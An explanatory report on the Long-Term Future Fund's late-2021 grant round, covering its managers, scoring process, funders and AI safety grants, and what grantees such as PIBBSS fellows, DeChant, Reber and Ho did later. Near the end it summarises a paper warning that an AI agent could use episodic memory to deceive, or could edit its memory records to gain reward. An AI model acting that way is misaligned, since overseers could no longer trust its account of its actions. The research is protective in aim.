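# The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 grant report and its AI safety grants

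## What was this grant round, and who made the decisions?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, especially work on the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and pandemics. EA Funds, an organisation associated with effective altruism, ran it alongside several other funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how money and effort can do the most good, and the LTFF served its longtermist wing, which gives great weight to the welfare of future generations. The fund opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. By then it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count.

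On 18 August 2022, the fund published a payout report on its late 2021 grants, about eight months after the last of them. Four fund managers had evaluated the applications and wrote the report: Asya Bergal (the chair), Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger. The report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues 2022, in *Long-Term Future Fund*) lists a total of $2,081,577 for 34 grantees, and gives the amount and purpose of 32 grants. Half of the 32 paid for work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, or AI governance, which concerns the rules and institutions around them.

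### The managers

All four worked for the fund part-time. In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund described its managers as volunteers, and Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that they usually worked three to ten hours a week. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund said it chose this model because it wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the same kind of work as its grantees. A former manager who commented on Bergal's post saw a drawback in giving "a fair amount of power" to very busy people with little training or support.

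Habryka had served the longest. Bergal joined in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021, after Matt Wage left. She also worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Gleave joined later in 2020. Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started as a guest manager, a temporary, closely supervised post, and became a regular manager in mid-2021.

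### From application to grant

Until 2021 the fund held three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. EA Funds then opened the LTFF to applications at any time, for sums from $1,000 to $500,000 and occasionally more, and aimed to evaluate most within 21 days and all within 42. The "round" of late 2021 was therefore a period with no common deadline. Bergal had pushed for the change. In 2023 she guessed that it had brought the fund good applications that other funders never saw, though it also left part-time managers with a steady stream of separate deadlines. From January 2022 to April 2023 the median response time was 29 days. In early 2025 the LTFF went back to fixed rounds on a trial basis.

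Managers first turned down applications that had little to do with the long-term future, such as proposals for animal shelters or criminal justice reform, a step the fund called desk rejection. One manager then took charge of each remaining application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, historically between 2.0 and 2.5.

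The Long-Term Future Fund gave this account of the scoring in 2023, but its managers were already voting by score in early 2021. According to its *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the six managers (counting guests) gave one AI safety grant the highest possible score, a fifth scored it lower, and the sixth did not score it.

When few people vote, averaging gives one enthusiast a lot of weight. If the lead evaluator gives +5 and a single colleague gives 0, the average is 2.5, which clears a threshold of 2.0. If a second colleague also gives 0, the average falls to about 1.7 and the application fails. The managers also tended to favour the enthusiast. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *May 2023 to March 2024*, described a general policy of funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, on the theory that one person's excitement is a better guide to rare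 big successes than consensus is.

The fund's managers examined some grants more closely than others. Habryka wrote that he had not looked closely at a $70,000 grant to David Manheim for work on biological risk and policy, because the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford would gladly have paid Manheim if it could. He also spent little time on a $3,200 forecasting project, because the sum was small. Hubinger recommended one $44,552 grant largely on the word of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that had referred the application.

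Managers sometimes recused themselves when they knew an applicant well. In the spring of 2021, Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion on a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, an independent AI safety researcher who was working with him. The December report lists a further $17,355 grant to Shimi among those Hubinger evaluated, with no recusal note. Bergal and colleagues did not explain the difference, but the two men may have stopped working together by then.

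Grantees read their entries before publication and could decline a public report. The fund had made public reports optional earlier in 2021, and Bergal thought this brought in better applications.

### The size of the round

The fund published three payout reports on its grantmaking in 2021. The first reached back to November 2020, and the periods differ in length.

| Report | Total | Grantees | Average per grantee |
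|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 | $61,141 |
| July 2021 | $982,469 | 18 | $54,582 |
| December 2021 | $2,081,577 | 34 | $61,223 |

The total for late 2021 was 26% above the May figure and more than double the total that Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021*. The average grant size hardly changed, so the growth came from making more grants. Grants in the three reports total $4.7 million, compared with $1.4 million in all of 2020. In May, the managers had expected to be able to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021.

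Several decisions in the December round did not lead to ordinary public grants. Two grantees asked the fund to leave their grants out of the report. Three others withdrew after the fund had approved them for a total of $102,000. The managers also recommended two grants to private donors instead of paying them from the fund: $50,000 for the AI safety researcher John Wentworth and $60,000 for Peter Hartree, a former employee of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They did this out of legal caution. Wentworth's open-ended research might have fallen outside what a charity can pay for, and Habryka noted that the public benefit of "independent study" is sometimes hard to prove. Both referrals were among the three public grants that Bergal picked out as the most exciting of the round.

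### Where the money came from

In the second half of 2021 the fund applied to larger funders so that it could pay for every application its managers judged good enough. At the end of the year it received $1,417,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy. The two grants total exactly $4 million, which suggests that one funder set its amount with the other's in mind, though Bergal did not say so. The total is nearly twice the cost of the round, so at least $1.9 million must have gone to later grants.

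The SFF money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had already given the LTFF $675,000 through SFF earlier in 2021. In SFF's procedure, a panel of recommenders estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the donors decide how far to follow each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Habryka as one of the six recommenders, so he was advising donors in a round that supported a fund he helped to manage. The announcement does not make clear whether he assessed the LTFF's application.

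Bergal, who chaired the fund, also worked for Open Philanthropy, the larger of the fund's two new institutional donors. In a disclaimer above the grants she had evaluated, she wrote that the views were hers and not her employer's. She also wrote that a grant from the LTFF did not make an applicant more likely to get money from Open Philanthropy, nor did a refusal make it less likely. The disclaimer did not address the fact that she chaired a fund her employer gave money to.

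She also guessed that donations from smaller funders would no longer be enough and that the LTFF would mainly rely on larger ones. This fitted 2022 well. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote that August that a large proportion of its money came from Open Philanthropy. The forecast did not hold for long, because in 2023 EA Funds began to separate from Open Philanthropy, and the chairs of two of its funds, Bergal among them, planned to step down because they worked at Open Philanthropy. By 2024 Zhang and colleagues expected the LTFF to depend more on individual donations than it had in 2022 and earlier.

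### The acceptance rate

The fund accepted 54% of the applications it evaluated in late 2021, excluding desk rejections. In a comment on the report, the forecaster Nuño Sempere called this "pretty high" and wondered whether it meant far more people should be applying. Linch Zhang, who became a fund manager in January 2022 and had no part in this round, replied that good applications were scarcer than money. He thought a rate of about half was normal for the applicants the fund attracted, and compared it with an Open Philanthropy programme for building longtermist communities. That programme received 94 applications, about 24 of them off-topic. Of the rest, it funded 25 and rejected 28, an acceptance rate of 47% among those it had decided. Parikh added in the same discussion that the fund managers' time was also a limit.

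The 54% acceptance rate overstates an average applicant's chances because it leaves out everyone who failed the scope check. Another reader asked how many of these desk rejections there had been, but Zhang, who did not handle them, gave no number. The next report, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, gives an acceptance rate for January 2022 to April 2023 of 50.0% without desk rejections and 37.4% with them, so about a quarter of all applications failed the scope check. If the same was true in late 2021, the fund accepted about 40% of everyone who applied.

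The rate then fell by more than half. From May 2023 to March 2024, the fund accepted 159 of the 672 applications it evaluated (23.7%), or 19.3% of all 825 it received. Zhang and colleagues explained that the managers had raised their bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available for longtermist projects, and again in 2023, when the fund ran short of cash. Bergal linked the first shortage to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also led more people to apply to the LTFF. The scoring threshold, previously 2.0 to 2.5, was 2.9 in 2023. Zhang's reply to Sempere fairly described the situation in August 2022, but about a year later the fund was appealing for donations because money had become the tighter limit.

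### The division between AI and other work

Sixteen of the 32 itemised grants, worth $566,027 in total, had no stated connection with AI. Six of them, worth $352,010, concerned biology and pandemics, including $250,000 for a biology degree. The Center for Election Science received $50,000 to campaign for approval voting, in which voters can choose as many candidates as they like. The public health professor Nick Wilson received $27,000 to study islands that might survive a catastrophe that blocks out the sun. Smaller sums went to forecasting, a conference and a writer on the study of progress. The managers could define a grant loosely. Hartree's $60,000, for example, was for six months of independent study and a few "special projects". The day after the report appeared, he wrote that he had spent less than expected and that the money would last eleven months, from October 2021 to the end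 of August 2022. In that time he had begun several projects, including audio recordings of papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The managers did not sort their grants by subject. The breakdown below counts a grant as AI-related if its purpose or write-up mentions AI safety, alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or AI governance.

| Evaluating manager | Itemised grants | Amount | AI grants | AI amount |
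|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | 7 | $716,907 | 7 | $716,907 |
| Asya Bergal | 9 | $508,886 | 2 | $189,551 |
| Oliver Habryka | 9 | $336,364 | 2 | $166,672 |
| Adam Gleave | 7 | $212,945 | 5 | $135,945 |
| Total | 32 | $1,775,102 | 16 | $1,209,075 |

Under the table's classification, AI work received $1,209,075 of the $1,775,102 itemised, or 68%, and Hubinger was the lead evaluator for well over half of that money. A few grants are borderline. Habryka's $45,000 for an apprenticeship with Wentworth counts as AI work only because of the write-up, and excluding the grant would lower the AI share to 66%. Including two small grants for work on existential risk in general, $10,147 together, would instead raise the share to 69%.

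## Which AI research projects and programmes were funded, and why?

Eight of the 16 AI grants paid for research projects, a research fellowship or people already working on AI safety. The amounts Bergal and colleagues reported for these eight grants total $856,031, or 71% of the AI funding.

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship | $305,000 | Summer fellowship for interdisciplinary alignment research | Hubinger |
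| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $250,000 | A year's salary for a developer to write a library of Seldonian (safe and fair) machine learning algorithms | Hubinger |
| Noemi Dreksler | $99,550.89 | Two years of public and expert surveys on AI governance and forecasting | Bergal |
| Anonymous | $90,000 | Six months' salary for alignment research | Bergal |
| John Wentworth | $50,000 | Six months' salary for general research | Hubinger |
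| Anonymous | $30,000 | More time for technical AI safety research | Hubinger |
| Adam Shimi | $17,355 | "Slack money" for greater productivity in alignment research | Hubinger |
| Anonymous ("Gurkenglas") | $14,125 | Three months' salary to build an interpretability tool | Gleave |

PIBBSS and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received almost two thirds of this money. Hubinger recorded a serious doubt about each grant, but none about the three smaller grants he evaluated, which went to researchers whose work he already knew and liked.

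### The PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Its summer fellowship pairs fellows with experienced AI safety researchers for projects that draw on the fellows' fields. Hubinger gave the connections between evolution and AI safety as an example.

The fund made the grant mainly because the mentors were a strong group and were excited to take part. The mentors would also choose the projects, so newcomers would not have to guess which questions mattered. Hubinger worried that people with little background in effective altruism or AI safety might return to their old fields after their summer project. He recommended the grant anyway, because he thought AI safety badly needed such people and because the fund would at least learn how well they could be retained.

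PIBBSS ran the first fellowship from mid-June to early September 2022. It received 121 applications, interviewed about 40 people and ended up with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and the rest from biology, economics, chemistry and computational social science. Only four had worked through technical arguments about AI risk before, and six had almost no previous contact with the subject. Hubinger had been unsure about people with backgrounds like these.

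Each fellow received $3,000 a month, so twenty stipends for three months come to about $180,000. If the LTFF was the only funder, that would leave $125,000 of the grant for travel, two retreats and running costs.

After that summer, the organisers wrote that the worry about retention had not been confirmed, but that it was "largely too early to tell". They believed the programme had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows. Some had changed their research direction and some had taken jobs, but the organisers did not say how many had done either. In *Retrospective*, Nešić (2024) was more confident about the second fellowship, held in 2023. He and his co-organiser were "positively surprised" by the fellows' lasting commitment, and thought they had brought more people into the field than the year before. The 18 fellows in 2023 also had about three more years of research experience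 on average than the first group, so the improvement may be due as much to selection as to the programme.

These are the organisers' judgements of their own programme, and there is little outside evidence. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of 647 alumni of such programmes, lists three of its 31 PIBBSS alumni as having gone on to another fellowship (9.7%, against 11.1% for the whole dataset). That figure does not count fellows who took jobs in AI safety or returned to a university to work on it. In mid-2026 PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research, but did not say how many still worked on AI safety. Assessing Hubinger's argument requires a retention rate, but PIBBSS has mostly offered individual success stories.

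The organisers learned more from the 2022 fellowship about whether ideas from other fields could be put to use. They judged that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress. Projects on the general theory of agents, complex systems and minds did best, and about half of them gained momentum. Projects on the machine learning systems that companies actually build had more trouble, and those that succeeded tended to have fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers illustrated the difficulty with evolution, Hubinger's own example. Researchers did not understand how evolution and deep learning correspond well enough to apply a result from one to the other.

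Fellows also published little during the programme, partly because academics preferred to wait until they had a full paper. PIBBSS says one project from that summer, on a learning system that generates its own motivation, appeared at the cognitive science conference CogSci in 2024. The mentors, who had been the main reason for the grant, were fairly satisfied. Eight of the ten who answered a survey said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

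The PIBBSS fellowship grew after the LTFF's early support. The grants database gives a later date for that support than the 2021 report does. Open Philanthropy gave $239,000 in March 2023 and a further $1,686,290 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)* and *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The LTFF also helped fund the 2024 fellowship, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* for that year. Matthew Clarke, a 2024 fellow, moved from biomedical research into interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, held its 2026 summer fellowship in London and planned its first winter fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026.

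### The Seldonian library

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, was to employ a software developer for Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The developer was to make Thomas's approach to safe machine learning easy for others to use.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), set out this approach and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Ordinary machine learning algorithms look for the model that scores best on some objective. A user who wants to prevent a certain harm has to build a penalty for it into the objective and work out how large the penalty should be, which takes expertise that a doctor or a hiring manager may not have. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user states what counts as harmful behaviour and how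 large a chance of failure is acceptable. The algorithm's designer then has to make sure that it satisfies this constraint:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from the data. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. The number δ is the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model. If δ is 0.05, then across all the datasets it might have received, the algorithm may return an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time. The user separately specifies how often a model may misbehave in use when defining g.

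A common design splits the data in two, using one part to train a candidate model and the other for a safety test. The algorithm uses the test results to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a user sets δ to 0.05 and will accept harmful answers in at most 10% of cases, so g is the share of harmful answers minus 0.10. The candidate gives harmful answers in 8% of the test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the statistical tools that Thomas and his colleagues used, adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), where m is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the upper bound is 11.9%, so the algorithm returns no model even though the candidate may well be safe. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 1.2 points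 and the bound to 9.2%, so the model passes.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exam scores. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety* page. The Seldonian versions kept the expected gap within 0.05 points with a probability of about 95%. In a second experiment, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes, under the rule that low blood sugar must not become more common. It followed the rule in all 200 trials, while a standard algorithm often broke it even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

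The drawback of these guarantees is that the algorithm needs enough data to be confident and sometimes returns nothing. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits the average amount of harm, which gives tighter bounds on average but allows occasional violations.

Hubinger thought that the Seldonian framework "centers real safety concerns in a useful way", but he was less excited about the existing algorithms. Thomas's group took a similar view of its own work. UMass called the algorithms "surprisingly simple" and hoped that other researchers would improve on them. This makes the grant slightly odd, because a software library mostly helps people use existing algorithms. Hubinger argued that the grant would help Thomas keep pushing the general framework.

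Thomas and colleagues wrote that the framework does not give machines human values or prevent harmful behaviour that the user never considered. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about such behaviour.

Hubinger's main reservation was that Thomas had very little experience hiring and managing engineers and might struggle to turn the money into working software. BERI and Hubinger gave him some help with this.

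The library was released. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents two Python libraries and a graphical interface in which users build their own constraints. For instance, a user could require, with 99.9% confidence, that the shares of men and women who get a loan differ by no more than 15 percentage points. Austin Hoag, the lead engineer, worked at BERI. The paper acknowledges a gift from BERI and not the LTFF, but the employer, the professor and the product all match the grant. At the time, six groups of graduate students at the university were trying the toolkit on their own problems. In the paper's demonstration, on invented house prices, the toolkit needed about 1,000 data points before it returned any model. Its predictions were less accurate than those of ordinary regression, but it never broke the fairness rule, which ordinary regression always broke.

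Thomas and Hoag, who had moved to Sony AI, later co-authored *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which applied the framework to language models. The researchers trained small models to be as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmfulness below a limit. With δ at 0.1, the method produced no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee well. However, the guarantee covers only the harm that a second trained model detects when it scores the answers. The proof also depends on people sending the same kinds of prompts after release as in training.

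Chittepu and colleagues thanked the LTFF for supporting SCALAR, another laboratory at the same university. This work shows that Thomas continued to develop the framework, as Hubinger had hoped, but the acknowledgement does not show that the 2021 grant paid for any of it.

### A specialist in surveys

Noemi Dreksler applied for two years of funding to run surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which did not yet exist as an organisation. Bergal's entry lists $99,550.89, or just under $50,000 a year, but the grants database has a higher figure.

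Dreksler had three projects under way. The first was a large survey of public attitudes to AI in several countries, following up a 2019 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The second was a survey of AI researchers, with the results still to be analysed and publicised. The third was a survey of economists about what they expected of AI and "high-level machine intelligence", and what it would mean for the economy. She suggested later surveys of policymakers and AI ethics experts, and a study of whether people's views on AI governance depend on how far they see AI systems as having minds.

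Bergal was most interested in the survey of economists, but she also made a broader argument for specialisation. Designing a questionnaire, finding respondents and analysing the answers all take skill, and someone who did only this work could become unusually efficient at it. Others in AI governance could then easily request a survey when they had a decision to make, instead of learning to run one themselves. This argument depends on there being enough requests, and Bergal did not say who would make them. Dreksler's three current projects gave the grant value even without that demand.

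### An interpretability tool

The researcher known as Gurkenglas asked for three months' salary to build a tool that would show what the parts of a neural network do. A network consists of many units called neurons. Each takes in numbers and outputs one number, its activation.

The proposal was for a tool that would find which changes to a neuron's inputs leave its activation unchanged. For example, a neuron that adds two numbers has the same activation for 3 and 5 as for 4 and 4, because raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on the sum. Knowing which changes have no effect helps show what the neuron responds to. The tool would also use this to detect modules, which are groups of neurons that do a job together. If the same changes have no effect on several neurons, those neurons probably depend on the same features of the input and may belong to one module.

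Gleave thought this kind of research could help people inspect a network before releasing it, learn how networks represent the world, and perhaps give better feedback during training. He found the approach novel but "somewhat speculative", and he did not spell out why. One difficulty is that a great many changes to the input leave a neuron's activation unchanged, and most of them reveal very little. For a 10,000-pixel image, a single neuron's activation will usually stay the same along 9,999 independent directions of small change. Another difficulty is that a network may have no neat modules to find. Gleave thought the idea was worth $14,125 and was willing to renew the grant if the results were promising.

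### Money for people with a track record

For the remaining four grants, worth $187,355, the managers described no particular project. They paid because they trusted the researcher.

Bergal explained the $90,000 grant to an anonymous alignment researcher in one sentence, saying that the person had a strong track record and would work independently for six months. Gleave wrote a full paragraph about Gurkenglas's grant, which was less than a sixth of the size. Bergal's explanation was short partly because details of past work could identify the researcher. The anonymity also means that donors had to take Bergal's word for the track record and cannot check what the grant produced, whereas they can check the Seldonian library.

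Two grants were meant to help researchers get more done. Hubinger recommended $30,000 to free up time for an anonymous technical researcher whose work had excited him. He thought that many good people in AI safety spent too little on their own productivity, and that outside money could correct this. Shimi received $17,355 to top up an earlier LTFF grant for his independent research, because he was short of money and thought he would work better with more. Hubinger called this "a very robustly good grant", reasoning that the fund already liked Shimi's research and that Shimi was well placed to know what would help him. Almost any researcher the fund already supported could make the same case, though, and Hubinger did not say how much more work he expected the money to produce.

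John Wentworth received $50,000 for six months of "general research". The LTFF had previously funded him for more specific projects, and Hubinger had been "consistently impressed" with the results. Hubinger now considered him experienced enough to choose his own questions. The grant came to about $8,300 a month, compared with $15,000 a month for the anonymous researcher.

Wentworth's freedom to work on almost anything was also why the managers referred his grant to a private donor. When an applicant proposes a specific project, the managers can check in advance whether a charity may pay for it, but they could not do this for Wentworth's work. The anonymous researcher's $90,000 came from the fund itself, perhaps because the grant's stated purpose was alignment research rather than research in general. By the time the report appeared, the managers intended to make future grants like Wentworth's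 through EA Funds.

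## Who was paid to study or enter the field, and why?

The other eight AI grants, worth $353,044, went mostly to people who were still studying or had only recently turned to AI safety or AI governance. People in the field call these upskilling grants, which pay for someone to study, finish a degree or gain experience before doing the work the funder hopes for. Four of the eight grants supported people doing PhDs and received 68% of the money.

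| Grantee | Amount | Purpose | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline Jeanmaire | $121,672 | Two years of a public policy PhD in Europe, with a focus on AI safety | Habryka |
| Chad DeChant | $90,000 | Finishing a computer science PhD on AI agents that report their actions accurately | Gleave |
| Aysajan Eziz | $45,000 | Nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth | Habryka |
| Anonymous (two people) | $44,552 | Learning to do infrastructure work for AI alignment | Hubinger |
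| David Reber | $20,000 | 9.5 months of help with productivity, to read about AI safety and find mentors | Hubinger |
| Benedikt Hoeltgen | $19,020 | Ten months' salary for AI safety research | Gleave |
| Anonymous | $8,000 | Five-month salary top-up while finishing a PhD in AI governance | Gleave |
| Anson Ho | $4,800 | Three-month project on the speed of AI takeoff | Gleave |

### Gaps in funding

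DeChant was in the last year of his PhD at Columbia University. He had recently changed advisers to study how AI agents might describe their own actions in ordinary language, but his new adviser, Daniel Bauer, had no grant to support him. Gleave argued for funding DeChant mainly because of his career plans. DeChant had taught a course on AI safety, ethics and policy and wanted to combine technical work with governance, and many jobs that combine the two require a PhD. Gleave was more cautious about the research, but thought it could plausibly help with long-term safety.

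The anonymous governance student had a low stipend and lived somewhere expensive. Gleave had heard good things about the student's work from experts, and $1,600 a month for five months seemed a small amount to pay to keep money worries from interfering with that work.

Grants like these look cheap because someone else has already paid for years of training. Their value for money depends on what the student would have done otherwise, which Gleave did not discuss in DeChant's case. DeChant might have left without a degree, found teaching work, or gone back to a topic with funding. In that last case, the grant would have changed the subject of his thesis more than his chances of finishing it.

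### Bets on a mentor

Habryka wrote that he "had little information on Aysajan", but recommended $45,000 because he thought Wentworth's alignment research was among the most promising anywhere and wanted more people working on it. Including $50,000 for Wentworth himself, the managers gave $95,000 to one research programme in one round. The success of both grants probably depended on Wentworth's ideas, although an apprentice can use the skills elsewhere if they turn out badly.

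Gleave also considered supervision important, but Bergal and colleagues reported more about the applicants in his two cases. Hoeltgen had published several philosophy papers as an undergraduate and switched to machine learning for his master's degree after talking to 80,000 Hours. The grant paid for him to join Yarin Gal's group at Oxford and work with Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner. He had not yet chosen between studying interpretability and studying scaling laws, which describe how AI performance changes with the size of models and the amount of training. Gleave expected the experience to help Hoeltgen get into a leading PhD programme or a research job, so the exact topic mattered less than it would have for an established researcher.

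Ho had just graduated in physics from the University of St Andrews. He was to work with Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, on AI takeoff, which concerns how fast AI would improve once it approached human abilities and whether the improvement would be smooth or come in jumps. Gleave thought earlier work on the subject had been shallow. Ho was new to AI strategy, but he had a first-class degree and had taken an introductory course on AI safety.

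### Reber's time and the infrastructure grant

Reber was doing an AI PhD at Columbia. Hubinger agreed to pay for "strategic outsourcing", presumably hiring people to do some of Reber's tasks, so that Reber had time to read about AI safety and look for mentors. The managers refused to pay for a full teaching buyout, which would have released him from teaching. Hubinger explained that teaching was probably of some value to Reber at that stage, and that the managers were too unsure about his research to pay for that much more time on it.

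The $44,552 infrastructure grant went to two people working on operations and community projects for AI safety, one of whom already had three months of funding from Open Philanthropy. Hubinger called them promising. The LTFF relied on the recommendation of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which knew that kind of work better. This saved the LTFF's managers time but meant they added little scrutiny of their own, so they would probably have missed a mistake by the first evaluator.

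### Two expensive degrees

Jeanmaire's $121,672 grant was the largest of the eight and the fourth largest of all 32 in the report. Her entry states the grant's purpose but not the reasons for making it. Bergal had written that the fund would probably publish one-sentence summaries of most grants and write more about large or especially interesting ones, yet a $3,200 forecasting project got a full paragraph from Habryka and Jeanmaire's PhD got none. Grantees could influence what the fund published about them, so the omission may not have been Habryka's choice. Donors still could not know why the managers preferred this PhD to another use of the money.

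The grant that best shows how the managers thought about degrees was outside AI. Kristaps Zilgalvis, who lived in Belgium, received $250,000 for four years of tuition, housing and meals at the University of California San Diego, where he would study biology to reduce existential risks from biological threats. His degree cost more than the seven smaller grants in the table combined.

Bergal had spoken to Zilgalvis and found he understood the subject reasonably well. He also had a good reference from a biosecurity researcher he had worked with. International students find it very hard to get funding for American degrees. Zilgalvis had told the fund that without a grant he would either work for a few years to save money or take out a large loan.

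She argued more broadly that attending a good American or British university raises a person's expected impact by improving their career prospects and putting them near other people working on the long-term future for several years. She thought the case was stronger for better universities, for those close to an important hub, and for those where more students took the long-term future seriously. She cited a website that ranked San Diego tenth in the world for biological sciences as evidence of its quality, but did not say how San Diego did on the other two points.

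Bergal also worried that paying for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who "feign interest in a priority cause". A free degree is useful to almost anyone, including people who don't care about alignment and would get little from an apprenticeship with Wentworth. Young applicants also have short track records, so managers have less to check their claims against. In the discussion of the report, Parikh pointed out that the form took less than an hour and that people could ask for very large sums. Even a 1% chance of $250,000 is worth $2,500, for an hour's work. Parikh meant to encourage sincere people to apply, but insincere people have the same incentive. A reference from a former supervisor, like the one Zilgalvis had, is some protection.

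### What DeChant, Reber and Ho did next

DeChant finished his PhD under Bauer. According to DeChant's website, his dissertation was about robots that remember and report on their past actions, as the fund had intended, and he then took a postdoctoral position at New York University.

*Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions* (DeChant, Akinola and Bauer, 2023) acknowledges the LTFF's support for DeChant. The researchers built a system that describes what a robot has done in a simulated home. An image-recognition network processes frames from the robot's camera, a small connecting network converts the results into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes an answer. The researchers trained the system on nine types of question, such as what the robot did just before it went to the bin, and on short and long summaries.

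The system got 85% of the long summaries exactly right in rooms it had seen in training and 47.5% in new rooms, though about 95% of the words it used in new rooms also appeared in the correct version. Learning to answer questions also helped it to summarise. When the researchers left five objects out of the summary training but kept them in the questions, the system still got 52% of the long summaries involving those objects right in familiar rooms, compared with none without the questions. Only questions about the order of the robot's actions had this effect.

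The system's mistakes were often consistent between its answers and its summaries. In one case it mistook a book for a pen in an answer and in both summaries. For one type of question about the order of actions, 73% of the objects it wrongly left out of its answers were also missing from its long summaries. A supervisor who checks a summary by asking a follow-up question may therefore get an answer with the same mistake.

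*Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* (2022), an earlier paper from the project, warned that people might come to trust such reports too much and be unprepared for errors or for false reports from a hacked robot. A robot that can describe its past actions could also reveal its owner's activities to other people.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, examined the dangers of the memory that such reports require. Episodic memory is an agent's record of particular events it took part in. It would help people monitor the agent, but it could also help the agent plan, deceive and work out what situation it is in. DeChant proposed that people should be able to read an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, but that the agent should not be able to edit them. An agent that could edit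 its memories might earn a higher reward by changing its record of what it did instead of changing what it does. DeChant also raised questions for regulators, which makes the paper close to the mixture of technical and policy work that Gleave had hoped for.

Reber moved to the University of Chicago and became a PhD student under Victor Veitch. He describes his research as working out what it means to find a human concept inside a language model, and how to test claims to have found one. He hopes it will help people monitor AI systems for deception and long-term planning. *RATE* (2024), which he wrote with Veitch and three others, presents a method for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The method estimates how much a particular attribute of an answer raises or lowers its score, so that developers can check whether the reward model gives higher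 scores to the attributes they want. The paper was published in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to ML Anthology's *Reber, David* page.

The paper credits the LTFF with partly supporting Reber but does not name the grant. His $20,000 grant was for 9.5 months of reading and finding mentors while he was at Columbia, so its connection to this later research is less direct than in DeChant's case.

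Ho, who received the least money, soon became one of the seven founding members of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies the development of AI. By October 2026 he was a senior researcher there. Much of the recent work listed on Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* page is about the economics of AI. The list includes a June 2026 proposal, with two colleagues, for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. The proposal bears directly on takeoff speed, the subject of his 2021 grant, because AI that does AI research could speed up its own development.

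### Outcomes without a comparison

All three men went on to do work that the fund wanted. That is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the work the fund caused. The managers chose people who already seemed likely to do well, and some of them would have done well without a grant. If the managers are good at spotting talent, their grantees' careers will look impressive even if the money makes little difference.

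If a $90,000 grant raises a student's chance of finishing a PhD from 20% to 95%, the fund pays $120,000 for each additional PhD ($90,000 divided by 0.75). If the student already had an 80% chance, the grant adds only 15 percentage points and the cost rises to $600,000. In both cases 95% of grantees finish, so an observer who looked them up later couldn't tell the two cases apart.

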